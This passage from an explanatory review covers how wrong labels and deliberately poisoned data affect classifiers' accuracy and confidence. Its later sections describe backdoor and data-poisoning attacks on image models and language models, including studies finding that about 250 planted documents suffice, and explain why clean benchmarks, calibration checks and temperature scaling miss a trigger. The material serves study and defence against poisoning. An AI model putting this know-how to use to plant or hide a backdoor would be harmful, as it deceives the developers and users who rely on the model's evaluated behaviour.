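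Learning the general pattern cannot reduce this loss any further, so the network can reduce it only by memorising the wrong labels. For each mislabelled image, the probability of the correct class falls and that of the recorded class rises, and for a while neither is clearly higher. Once the network has fitted the wrong labels, they no longer limit its confidence, and further training pushes the probability of every training label towards 1. Confidence on new images can then rise past 0.80 and eventually exceed the accuracy.

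Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a simple network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in 89 runs. They measured how much its predictions reveal about the wrong label once the correct class is known. This quantity rose on the training images but stayed near zero on new images with freshly drawn wrong labels, because the network cannot predict random errors on images it has never seen. When they replaced every training label with a wrong one, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned to avoid the correct class.

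Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks trained on clock arithmetic with 113 hours fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones. The same happened with a three-layer network on MNIST. Both experiments used the whole training set for each update, and Liu and Lu suggest that a wrong label then affects the weights more than a correct one. Developers normally update on small batches, so this exception may matter little in practice.

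A network can memorise wrong labels and still retain the general rule. When 80% of the labels were wrong, the whole network's ordinary output was poor, but Liu and Lu could still extract a part of it that did the arithmetic almost perfectly. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a similar result for small language models that learned four-digit addition from examples with some wrong answers.

### When stopping early helps

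If memorisation comes late, a developer can stop training before it sets in. In the experiments of *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021), test accuracy fell as the network memorised wrong labels, and a scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 75 (the 75th pass through the training data) sped up the memorisation. Choosing when to stop is harder without clean labels to test on. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) observes that a network starts to forget much of its training data when it begins to fit mislabelled examples, which can signal when to stop. Baygorrea and Gomes tried another signal, based on how far predictions are from both uniform guessing and certainty. It matched established stopping rules at noise rates up to 40%, but did much worse at higher rates and also did worse under pair noise.

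Large networks may not need early stopping to reach their best accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*) trained networks to tell 2,800 photographs of cats from 2,800 of dogs, and added 1,400 photographs of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. In small or shallow networks, the error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the network memorised the cars. Larger and deeper networks reached their best test accuracy after they had memorised every car. The result also held when the random labels were on cats and dogs.

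Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that this can happen in a simpler learner, a kernel method, which classifies an input by its similarity to the training inputs. In their model a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The kernel has a linear part of strength $\mu_1$, which learns the rule, and a remainder of strength $\mu_\star$, which can store individual labels. Early stopping helps exactly when

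$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \frac{a}{\sqrt{1-a^2}}, \qquad a = (1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

With 20% random labels, the boundary is at 0.83. Below it, test error keeps falling until the end of training because the kernel has enough room to store the random labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not explain how deep networks arrive at a similar arrangement.

*Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) describes cases, usually with little label noise, in which accuracy rises, falls and then rises above its first peak. According to *Forget Me Not* (2025), accuracy falls while the network is memorising wrong labels, and most of the examples it fits during the second rise are correctly labelled but hard.

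Stopping training early may limit overconfidence even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In one set of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's runs, most of them 2,000 epochs long, the test error levelled off but the training loss kept falling, because the gap between the top class's score and the others kept growing on the training images. They did not measure calibration, but if the gap also grows on new images, the classifier becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

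Khan and Misri saw calibration deteriorate in this way without any added noise. When they trained a model on 143 examples for 54 epochs instead of 4, ECE rose from 6.7% to 20.6%, while accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, a gain that could be chance. With 564 examples and 20 epochs, ECE rose from 5.3% to 13.1%.

### A decision model trained on wrong labels

Khan and Misri's main experiment, from November 2026, measured accuracy and confidence together as the share of wrong labels grew. Their classifier, Laya, reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. It builds on a language encoder with about 395 million parameters. Khan and Misri fine-tuned it for four epochs on 2,818 examples, corrupting a share of the labels in some runs, and tested it on 1,065 held-out examples whose labels they left alone.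 In confusable-pair noise, every corrupted label becomes the wrong option that clean models most often favour for that class. Adding the confidence gap to the accuracy gives the mean confidence:

| Training labels | Accuracy | Change in points | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (four runs) | 86.9% | | 93.5% | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| 10% symmetric noise | 86.7% | −0.2 | 82.1% | −4.6 | 6.4% |
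| 20% symmetric noise | 83.5% | −3.4 | 71.2% | −12.3 | 13.1% |
| 40% symmetric noise | 78.1% | −8.7 | 53.8% | −24.3 | 24.4% |
| 20% confusable-pair noise | 79.4% | −7.4 | 72.2% | −7.2 | 8.9% |

Confidence fell much faster than accuracy. At 40% symmetric noise, the model still classified 78% of the test examples correctly, but its average confidence was 54%. The mixing relation predicts about this large a fall for a model that has learned the noisy probabilities without memorising. Multiplying the clean model's 93.5% by the share of labels left intact gives 84%, 75% and 56% for the three symmetric runs, and the measured confidences are two to four points lower.

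The clean model was overconfident by 6.6 points, and the model trained with 10% noise was underconfident by 4.6. ECE hardly differed between them because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. A developer who compared only accuracy and ECE would therefore see almost no difference between the two models. But the noisy model's average confidence was 11 points lower, so a rule that refers every answer below 90% confidence to a person would probably refer many more answers.

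Confusable-pair noise reduced accuracy more than twice as much as symmetric noise at the same rate. Confidence fell by nearly the same amount in both cases, so the model trained with confusable-pair noise looks better calibrated only because it is wrong more often. Khan and Misri estimate from a fitted learning curve that the full set was equivalent to about 1,100 clean examples with 20% symmetric noise and about 455 with confusable-pair noise.

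Each noisy row of the table comes from a single run. For the 10% run, the 95% interval around the change of −0.2 points extends from −1.7 to +1.4, so a real loss of one point is quite possible. The larger losses are well outside chance variation among the test examples, but a second run could change them. A language model wrote all the messages and labels, including those in the test set, so the results are not direct evidence about human error.

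A more serious problem for the confidence figures is that the training software adjusts confidence at the end by temperature scaling, using a held-out tenth of the training file. In the noisy runs, that tenth had wrong labels too. Temperature scaling on wrong labels lowers confidence by itself, as Penso found with chest X-rays. Khan and Misri acknowledge that their underconfidence mixes this effect with whatever the model learned from wrong labels in training, and no run separates the two. Temperature scaling doesn't affect the fall in accuracy, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which is largest.

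### Why other experiments find overconfidence

Several other sources report that label noise makes classifiers overconfident. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama report it for a small network trained on artificial data. A manuscript that an AI system wrote as a trial of automated research concludes the same, and reports that ECE on CIFAR-10 rose with the noise level and over 100 epochs of training. The manuscript is included in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) and, with critical comments, in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). A rising ECE alone doesn't show overconfidence, since ECE also rose in Khan and Misri's runs as their model became less confident. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also links label noise to overconfidence, but in adversarial training, where a network is trained on images altered to fool it.

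These results are compatible with Khan and Misri's if the direction of the error depends on how much the network has memorised, since a network can memorise much more in a hundred epochs than in four. Khan and Misri did not check how many of the wrong labels their model had fitted.

The size of the network should matter for the same reason. Liu and Lu explain that a network too small to memorise the wrong labels still predicts the correct class for mislabelled examples, and lowers its probabilities to match how often the labels agree with its predictions. A larger network fits all the labels, with a large margin between the top class and the rest, and also becomes more confident on new inputs. This was an improvement in their arithmetic task because the larger networks were also more accurate, but a large network that gained confidence without gaining accuracy would be overconfident.

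The kind of labelling error also affects how far confidence can be trusted. Random errors conflict with the correct labels on similar examples, which keeps confidence down until the network memorises the wrong labels. Errors that follow a pattern conflict less. In the intensive-care ward example they don't conflict at all, so a model can be confidently wrong there without memorising anything.

Some of the disagreement may come from measuring confidence on different data. Suppose a network has memorised a training set with 20% wrong labels and assigns 97% confidence to each recorded label. Its accuracy is 100% against those labels, which makes it slightly underconfident, but only 80% against the correct classes, which makes it overconfident by 17 points. A hospital couldn't use either result to determine how often a 97% prediction on a new scan would be correct. To separate the explanations,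 an experimenter would have to keep the wrong labels fixed, vary the length of training, and use clean labels for any final adjustment of confidence.

### Errors that people make

Human labelling errors are seldom spread evenly across classes, as symmetric noise is. They are usually studied with CIFAR-10N, for which three paid annotators relabelled each training image in CIFAR-10. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) reports that the majority vote is wrong on 9.03% of images, the first annotator's label on 17.23%, and a "worst" version, which uses a wrong label wherever any annotator gave one, on 40.21%. The same annotations can therefore produce a fairly good dataset or a very bad one, depending on how a developer combines them.

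The three rates also suggest that the errors cluster on certain images. If each annotator erred independently on 17.23% of images, two or more would be wrong on about 8%, so the majority label could be wrong on at most about 8%. At least one annotator would be wrong on 43%. The actual majority error rate is higher, at 9%, and the actual rate of at least one error is lower, at 40%, as one would expect if some images are hard for everybody.

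Simulated labelling errors only partly resemble human ones. Islam and colleagues compared simulated labels with human disagreement on CIFAR-10H, where about 50 people labelled each test image. Labels derived from mildly degraded images came closest, while severe blur or pixel noise produced less human-like errors. The errors of Khan and Misri's second labeller, another language model, also followed a pattern. On questions with several options, it disagreed with the recorded answer 33 times and chose the confusable partner in 16 of these, compared with about 9 expected from random choice among the wrong options. Experiments with symmetric noise may therefore overestimate accuracy.

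Hanada and Futami used CIFAR-10N to test whether noisy human labels are enough to measure calibration. They merged the classes into "animal" and "vehicle" and estimated an existing image model's calibration error from the annotators' labels alone. The estimate was close to the error computed with the original labels, and both moved in the same direction when they recalibrated the model. This is encouraging, since real annotators may not satisfy the method's assumption of independent errors. But the test probably involved few labelling errors, because people rarely mistake an animal for a vehicle, and confusing a cat with a dog doesn't count as an error when both are animals.

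When people disagree about an unclear image, adjusting a model's confidence to match one "correct" label per image can itself miscalibrate the model. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) studied this on CIFAR-10H with an image classifier that was 97.3% accurate. Despite this high accuracy, the model's confidence did not accurately reflect how divided people were after standard temperature scaling, which left a calibration error of 4.29%. Using a separate temperature for each image did no better. A method that allowed for ambiguity reduced the error to 1.57% without extra annotations.

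### Language models fine-tuned on wrong labels

A large language model has already learned a great deal before anyone fine-tunes it, which might protect it from a few thousand bad labels. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested three older models on reviews labelled positive or negative, flipping a share of the training labels:

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
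|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

All three models lost less than four points of accuracy when 20% of the training labels were flipped. At 40%, Qwen2 was not far above random guessing, although most of its labels were still right and an ideal learner with enough data would have lost no accuracy. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, probably because of random variation between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. Typing and grammar errors in the reviews changed accuracy by less than one point. Li and Sen did not report calibration.

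Li and Sen fine-tuned Qwen2 and Llama-2 with a form of LoRA, a technique that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) argues that so few trainable weights can memorise only a limited number of wrong labels. Li and Sen cite earlier experiments in which LoRA and similar techniques withstood label noise better than full fine-tuning. Qwen2's collapse at 40% shows that this protection has limits. GPT-2, which they fully fine-tuned, held up better, but the two models differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

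### Low confidence as a warning

A model with the wrong level of confidence can still be useful if its least confident answers are the ones most likely to be wrong. Khan and Misri took the test examples that a model trained on clean labels got right and sorted them by that model's confidence. The models trained on noisy labels misclassified the least confident quarter first, so their errors were concentrated among the examples a cautious user would already check. However, a developer whose labels are all noisy has no clean-label model to sort the examples with.

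*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) tested whether a model's own uncertainty reveals which classes have corrupted labels. The experimenters swapped labels between two of six classes of simulated DNA sequences. They used three methods that make many predictions per input and measure uncertainty as the spread among them. With 15% of the labels swapped, the typical spread on the two classes grew at least 16-fold in every run. It grew little more at higher rates, so it indicated which classes had swapped labels but not how many were swapped.

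There may be better scores than confidence for deciding which answers to withhold. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* compares confidence with an ambiguity score, which reflects how much a prediction depends on which labels were wrong. On a medical dataset with 20% noisy labels, a model that withheld 40% of its answers made 6.6% fewer errors on the rest when it used ambiguity instead of confidence.

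Wrong labels can also distort the threshold below which a system withholds its answers. *IntroConformal* (2026) tested a model that describes images and leaves out claims whose confidence falls below a threshold, which is set so that at most 10% of the claims it keeps are false. Flipping 15% of the labels used to set the threshold raised the share of withheld claims from 25% to 77%, while the error rate fell from 5.4% to under 0.1%. *SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern in language models that judge which of two answers is better. With 20% of the labels flipped, many of its configurations withheld nearly every judgement.

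Random errors made both systems overcautious, as they usually do with conformal prediction sets. Overcaution is wasteful but relatively safe. *IntroConformal* warns that systematic errors could instead make the threshold too permissive.

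## Experiments with deliberately poisoned training data

Random labelling errors usually lower a classifier's confidence, and enough of them lower its accuracy too. An attacker who plants a backdoor, by contrast, wants ordinary test results to stay the same. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), like most work on the subject, counts an attack as successful only if it has both a high attack success rate and good accuracy on clean inputs. Published attacks are therefore mostly ones that left accuracy intact, which shows that poisoning can do this but not that it always does.

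### Why a backdoor can leave accuracy intact

Random wrong labels conflict with the correct labels of similar images, which lowers confidence or accuracy. A backdoor attack puts wrong labels only on images that contain the trigger, so these labels don't conflict with the rest of the data.

In the mixing relation, the matrix $T(x)$ leaves every label unchanged for an input without the trigger, and every row of $T(x)$ gives probability 1 to the target class for an input with it. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly learns the correct probabilities on ordinary inputs and predicts the target class with 100% confidence on inputs with the trigger. The labels from the intensive-care ward had the same structure by accident.

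Even a simple model can learn both behaviours. A linear classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the trigger is a white square in a corner that is otherwise black, large weights on those few pixels determine the output when the square is present and add almost nothing when it is absent. The attack can still cause some errors on ordinary images, because the relabelled images no longer serve as training examples of their correct class, and an ordinary image may happen to resemble the trigger.

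### Flipped labels and backdoors compared

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two kinds of corruption on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They trained three classical models on 8,000 images from each collection and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both separate classes with straight boundaries, while a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. In some runs they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label, which is ordinary symmetric noise although they call it an attack. In others they added a small white square to the same share of images and relabelled those images as class 0. At 20%, the changes in clean accuracy were:

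| Data and model | Accuracy without corruption | Change with flipped labels | Change with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | −7.1 points | −0.3 points | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | −5.0 | −1.2 | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | −0.8 | −0.5 | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | −5.0 | −1.0 | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | −6.0 | −3.3 | 99.4% |
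| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | −0.2 | −0.1 | 100% |

On MNIST, no backdoor changed accuracy on clean images by more than 1.15 percentage points at any of the three poisoning rates. The lowest attack success rate in the experiment was 96.7%, with 5% of the images poisoned, so 400 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work.

The random forest lost less than one point of accuracy under either label flipping or a backdoor, although flipping is usually the more visible of the two. This is probably because its trees make different mistakes and voting cancels most of them. Good accuracy therefore did not rule out a backdoor, or even 20% wrong labels. The forest was also the most accurate model on both collections, and its backdoor worked every time at 10% and 20% poisoning.

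The SVM on Fashion-MNIST is an exception in the other direction, because the backdoor lowered its accuracy by 3.3 points, from 76.7% to 73.4%. This may be because some clothes extend into the corner of the image where the trigger is placed, though Khan and Abusaqer did not test this. A developer who knew the uncorrupted baseline might notice the drop, but one who had only the poisoned model could easily blame a hard dataset. Each result comes from a single run, and one point is only 20 test images, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

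### Confidence on inputs with the trigger

Khan and Abusaqer did not measure confidence, but *Confidence Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports it for neural networks. Wang and colleagues gradually raised the share of poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and compared the network's confidence on poisoned and clean training images of the target class. When the attack success rate had reached 85%, average confidence was 95% on the poisoned images and 92% on the clean ones. The same tendency appeared with five kinds of backdoor. Wang and colleagues explain that a trigger acts as a shortcut, because all the poisoned images share one simple feature that leads to one label, whereas genuine members of a class vary in appearance.

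These figures come from training images, and confidence on new images could be lower. With an attack success rate of 85%, the model is right on at most 15% of triggered images from other classes. If its confidence on those images stays near 95%, it is overconfident by about 80 points.

A calibration test on ordinary images can't detect this gap, however large the test is. If a clean model and a backdoored model gave identical outputs on every image without the trigger, their accuracy, ECE and every other measure computed from those images would be the same. Even if one test image in 1,000 contained the trigger, an 80-point gap on the triggered images would add less than 0.1 points to the ECE.

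Recalibration would not help much either. Suppose a developer finds the model slightly overconfident on clean images and divides all its logits by 1.5. In a two-class problem, the model's confidence on a triggered image would fall only from 99.9% to 99.0%. If the office door camera identifies a stranger wearing the trigger sunglasses as the manager with 99% confidence, a guard who reviews only uncertain matches will never see the picture.

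A similar failure occurs when an attacker tampers with the input at the time of use rather than the training data. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports that low calibration error on clean inputs did not carry over to tampered ones. With one kind of tampering, average confidence was 76% but accuracy was 36.6%. Raising the confidence threshold rejected more answers without reliably removing the wrong ones. This is only an analogy for a backdoor, but in both cases a rule that accepts confident answers can accept wrong ones.

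An attacker can also target a model's confidence. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor in four language models that answer multiple-choice questions. The backdoor's trigger made the model spread its probability more evenly over the options without changing its top answer. In three of the models, a simple text trigger increased uncertainty on every test question, and in the fourth it did so on 97.2%. The backdoor did not affect accuracy on questions without the trigger.

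Because the answers stayed the same, even an accuracy test that included the trigger could have missed this backdoor. The trigger did lower confidence and enlarge the conformal prediction sets, so measuring either with the trigger present would have revealed it. Zeng and colleagues counted any increase in uncertainty as a success. Their attacker also controlled the fine-tuning itself, which gives more power than supplying bad data. The backdoor only lowered confidence, which is less dangerous than raising it.

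### Side effects on ordinary inputs

Some backdoors reduce a model's accuracy on clean data. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an attack on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.1%, but an attack on a face dataset reduced it from 83.9% to 79.8%, and one on part of ImageNet reduced it from 84% to 77%. All three attacks had success rates above 95%. The two larger losses would be obvious next to a clean model trained on the same task, but without one it's hard to say whether 77% is suspicious.

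The effects can also be too small or scattered to change overall accuracy. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, uses the term "side-effect inputs" for inputs that contain no trigger but that a backdoored model answers differently from a clean one. The report also says that inputs with a similar but not identical trigger may activate the backdoor. For example, if an employee buys sunglasses much like the attacker's, the door camera could identify them as the manager. An office might discover its backdoor this way, although it would probably attribute the first few cases to ordinary error.

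Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found that poisoned classifiers respond to several alternative triggers that nobody planted. People could find these without knowing the original trigger or seeing the training data. So people other than the attacker may be able to trigger a backdoored model, and the damage extends beyond the inputs the attacker had in mind. Such side effects can also help detect poisoning. ToxScreen, a 2026 method for language models, tries to use them, but theorems on detectability limit what any inspection can reliably find.

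### A few hundred documents

Large language models learn mostly from web text that nobody has checked line by line. Their output is usually not one of a few fixed classes, so *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) replaces clean accuracy with a broader set of measures that compare how poisoned and clean models behave on ordinary inputs. Researchers often make this comparison with standard benchmarks, such as collections of exam questions.

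In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. It worked in the largest models even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

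The harm from random label noise depends on the share of wrong labels, so adding enough clean data reduces it. Clean documents don't dilute a backdoor in the same way, probably because they don't contain the trigger and so provide no examples that conflict with the poisoned ones. A data audit that finds 99.99% of the documents clean would therefore be reassuring about random errors but nearly worthless against a backdoor of this kind.

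Training on clean data after the poisoning helps to some extent. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive the long further training that turns a raw language model into a commercial assistant. The 250-document result was for simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more poisoned documents.

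To look for side effects, the researchers tested a poisoned model with 6.9 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, and no score differed from the clean model's by more than one point. A separate, fine-tuned model showed a possible side effect, refusing 39% of harmless questions that sounded harmful, compared with 29% for a model fine-tuned without poison and 6% for the original. The test had only 100 questions, so the difference between 39% and 29% could be chance. Most of the increase over the original model evidently came from the fine-tuning rather than the poison.

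### Planted content in everyday tasks

Poisoned examples can also attach an unwanted behaviour to a whole task instead of a trigger. In Sun, Suri and colleagues' *PoisonForge* (2026), the attacker wants a model to insert a particular word, such as "Guatemala", into every poem it writes. The researchers fine-tuned 12 language models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The planted content appeared in 39% of outputs on average. With the attack design that worked best for each model, it appeared in more than 70% of outputs for 11 of the 12 models.

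They then compared each poisoned model with its original on three standard benchmarks. Across the 36 model-benchmark pairs, scores rose or fell by an average of 1.0 point. The largest change was a 3.4-point improvement. Leakage into unrelated tasks averaged under 0.5%, but it reached 6.6% in one configuration, which a user might well notice.

The benchmark results are less surprising than they may seem, since none of the three benchmarks involves writing poems. The results show that general ability survived, but developers can't conclude from them that the fine-tuning data was sound. They also compare poisoned models with models that had no fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning raised a score by two points and the poison lowered it by two, the comparison would show no change.

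*PoisonForge* also qualifies the idea that LoRA protects a model from bad data. In three models, the planted content appeared in 43.1% of outputs after LoRA and in 4.7% after full fine-tuning. LoRA's few trainable weights can store the pattern in ten consistent examples much more easily than hundreds of unrelated errors. But the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that higher learning rates make poisoning easier, so the learning rate alone might account for much of the difference.

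### Medical misinformation

Daniel Alber and colleagues tested the effect of planting false medical information in training data in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 invented articles. This was 0.001% of the training text, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports that the most popular open-source benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models.

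Here too the poisoning had side effects. According to TechSpot, the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the misinformation did not cover. The standard benchmarks did not detect this either, so a hospital would have to check the model's medical statements to catch the problem. The researchers proposed automating this check by comparing outputs with a database of medical relationships, and in a simulation this flagged 91.9% of the harmful content.

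### False facts and the decisions that depend on them

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, examined how much direct questions reveal about a planted falsehood. They trained eight language models on text that gave the wrong capital for certain countries, such as Berlin for France, and matched copies on the same text with the right capitals. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. This kind of corruption is easy to find if one knows which countries to ask about.

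They then used the models in a guessing game in which a model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. With the poisoned models, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matched copies. But accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers often pointed to a third city. Someone who saw only these wrong picks might not connect them with the planted fact.

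The matched copies also help to interpret benchmark scores. After one of the models had learned false capitals, its score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, fell by 4.39 points. The copy trained on true capitals lost only 0.31 points less, a difference that could be due to chance, so almost all of the loss came from the additional training. A change that appears after poisoning is therefore weak evidence of a side effect unless the comparison model had the same training with clean data.

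Confidence was sometimes more informative than the answers. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a test that checked only its answers would have passed it on those. But the true capital's average margin over the false one, measured in log-probability per token, had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15. If these were the only two possible answers, the model's confidence in the true capital would have fallen from near certainty to about 54%. A tester could treat this low confidence as a warning. It arises because the true and false statements conflict over the same question. A backdoor avoids this conflict, so low confidence gives no such warning there.

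Real misinformation can be harder to test for than a wrong capital. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. The models produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, so searching for that number would have missed the other 8 false claims.

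Correcting the facts did not always fix the decisions either. In three runs with a single model, Tian and Rizoiu trained first on the false capitals and then on the true ones. The model then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the guessing game was only 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same training on the true ones.

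## Wrong labels found in widely used datasets and deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers corrupted the data themselves, so they knew what was wrong with it and could usually test on clean labels. The developer of an ordinary classifier usually has neither advantage, and the only way to count the errors is to look at the examples again.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports such a check for all 400,000 pages of the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and carry one of 16 labels, such as "letter", "invoice" or "résumé". The benchmark's creators never defined these categories, so Larson and Leach first wrote criteria for each. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years comparing every page with its label, and the project lead reviewed every label they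 rejected or doubted.

About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of all pages, 5.2% fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belong in a different one, and 1.5% fit more than one. Error rates ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Of the "letters" that belonged in another category, 84% were memos, and of the "invoices" that did, 87% were budgets. This pattern is much closer to pair noise than to symmetric noise, and it appears in both the training and test data.

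### What an accuracy of 98.8% means

The most accurate model reported on RVL-CDIP scores 98.8%, so it disagrees with 1.2% of the test labels. If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong, as in the whole collection, then the model repeats the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the test pages (10.5% minus 1.2%), and each of these counts as a correct answer.

Larson and Leach found errors on 4,317 of the test set's 40,000 pages, but on 640 of these the recorded category is one of several valid ones, so a model that repeats it is correct. That leaves 3,677 wrong labels. The model disagrees with only 480 labels, so it repeats a wrong one on at least 3,197 pages, or 8.0%. By the same criteria, its true accuracy is at most 92.0%. If its average confidence matched its measured accuracy of 98.8%, it would look perfectly calibrated overall but be overconfident by almost 7 points. Many of these errors are unavoidable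 for any classifier that must choose a category, because 2,511 of the test pages fit none of the categories.

Larson and Leach could not check the 98.8% model page by page, but they checked LayoutLMv3, a network that reads a page's text, layout and image. On the 1,166 test pages that they moved to another category, LayoutLMv3 gave the old, wrong label for 75.8% and the corrected one for 15.7%. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies had learned the labellers' mistakes less thoroughly, giving the wrong label for 56.8% of these pages and the corrected one for 34.6%.

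| Model | Original test labels | Corrected test labels | Corrected test and training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 88.9% | 91.2% | 93.4% |
| BERT (text) | 92.3% | 93.1% | 95.7% |
| Word frequencies and image features | 93.1% | 94.8% | 97.1% |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout and image) | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Donut (image) | 95.2% | 94.9% | not retrained |

The corrected test set leaves out 3,553 pages that had no single agreed category, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons along a row. With the original labels, LayoutLMv3 scores 1.7 points higher than the classifier that combines word frequencies and image features. When the same two models are tested on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 scores 0.2 points lower. Retraining both on corrected labels puts LayoutLMv3 slightly ahead again. The combined classifier's results come from a single run, so the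 small gaps mean little. But the loss of a 1.7-point lead matters on a benchmark where successive versions of a model often differ by less than one point.

### How the models reproduced the errors

A model can predict a label that the content of the page does not support, partly by using an identification code printed on the page. During the lawsuits, the parties printed a code on each document they handed over, and about 92% of the pages in RVL-CDIP have one. Documents with neighbouring numbers tend to have the same label. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone, and it reached 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing.

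They then erased the codes from the test pages. On the 3,553 pages without an agreed category, seven image models' agreement with the recorded label fell by 11.6 to 18.3 points. On all other pages, it fell by only 2.2 to 3.6 points. After training on corrected labels, no model lost more than 1.5 points overall. So the models had used the codes mainly where the rest of the page offered little evidence for the recorded label. The codes resemble an accidental backdoor trigger, but they appear on nearly every test page, so ordinary test accuracy includes their effect.

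RVL-CDIP's test set also overlaps with its training set. At least 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, either a second scan of the same page or the same form filled in differently. Models trained on RVL-CDIP were 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate on the remaining test pages. Those pages were not simply harder, because image models not trained on RVL-CDIP scored about the same on them as on the full test set.

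A model could also repeat a wrong label because it memorised the label of a near-duplicate, but this cannot account for all of the repeated errors. LayoutLMv3 repeated the wrong label on 75.8% of the pages that Larson and Leach moved to another category, and they detected a near-duplicate for only 48.4% of those pages. At least 27% of the moved pages therefore had a repeated wrong label and no detected near-duplicate.

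### Confidence on documents from elsewhere

To see how the models would do outside the tobacco archive, Larson and Leach collected 1,002 newer documents that clearly belonged to one of the categories. They compared models trained on the original labels with copies trained on the corrected ones:

| Model | Training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
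| ResNet-50 (image) | Original | 62.1% | 90.2% | +28.1 |
| | Corrected | 75.5% | 93.2% | +17.7 |
| BERT | Original | 88.1% | 98.7% | +10.6 |
| | Corrected | 91.3% | 99.1% | +7.8 |
| LayoutLMv3 | Original | 81.3% | 95.9% | +14.6 |
| | Corrected | 95.1% | 98.5% | +3.4 |

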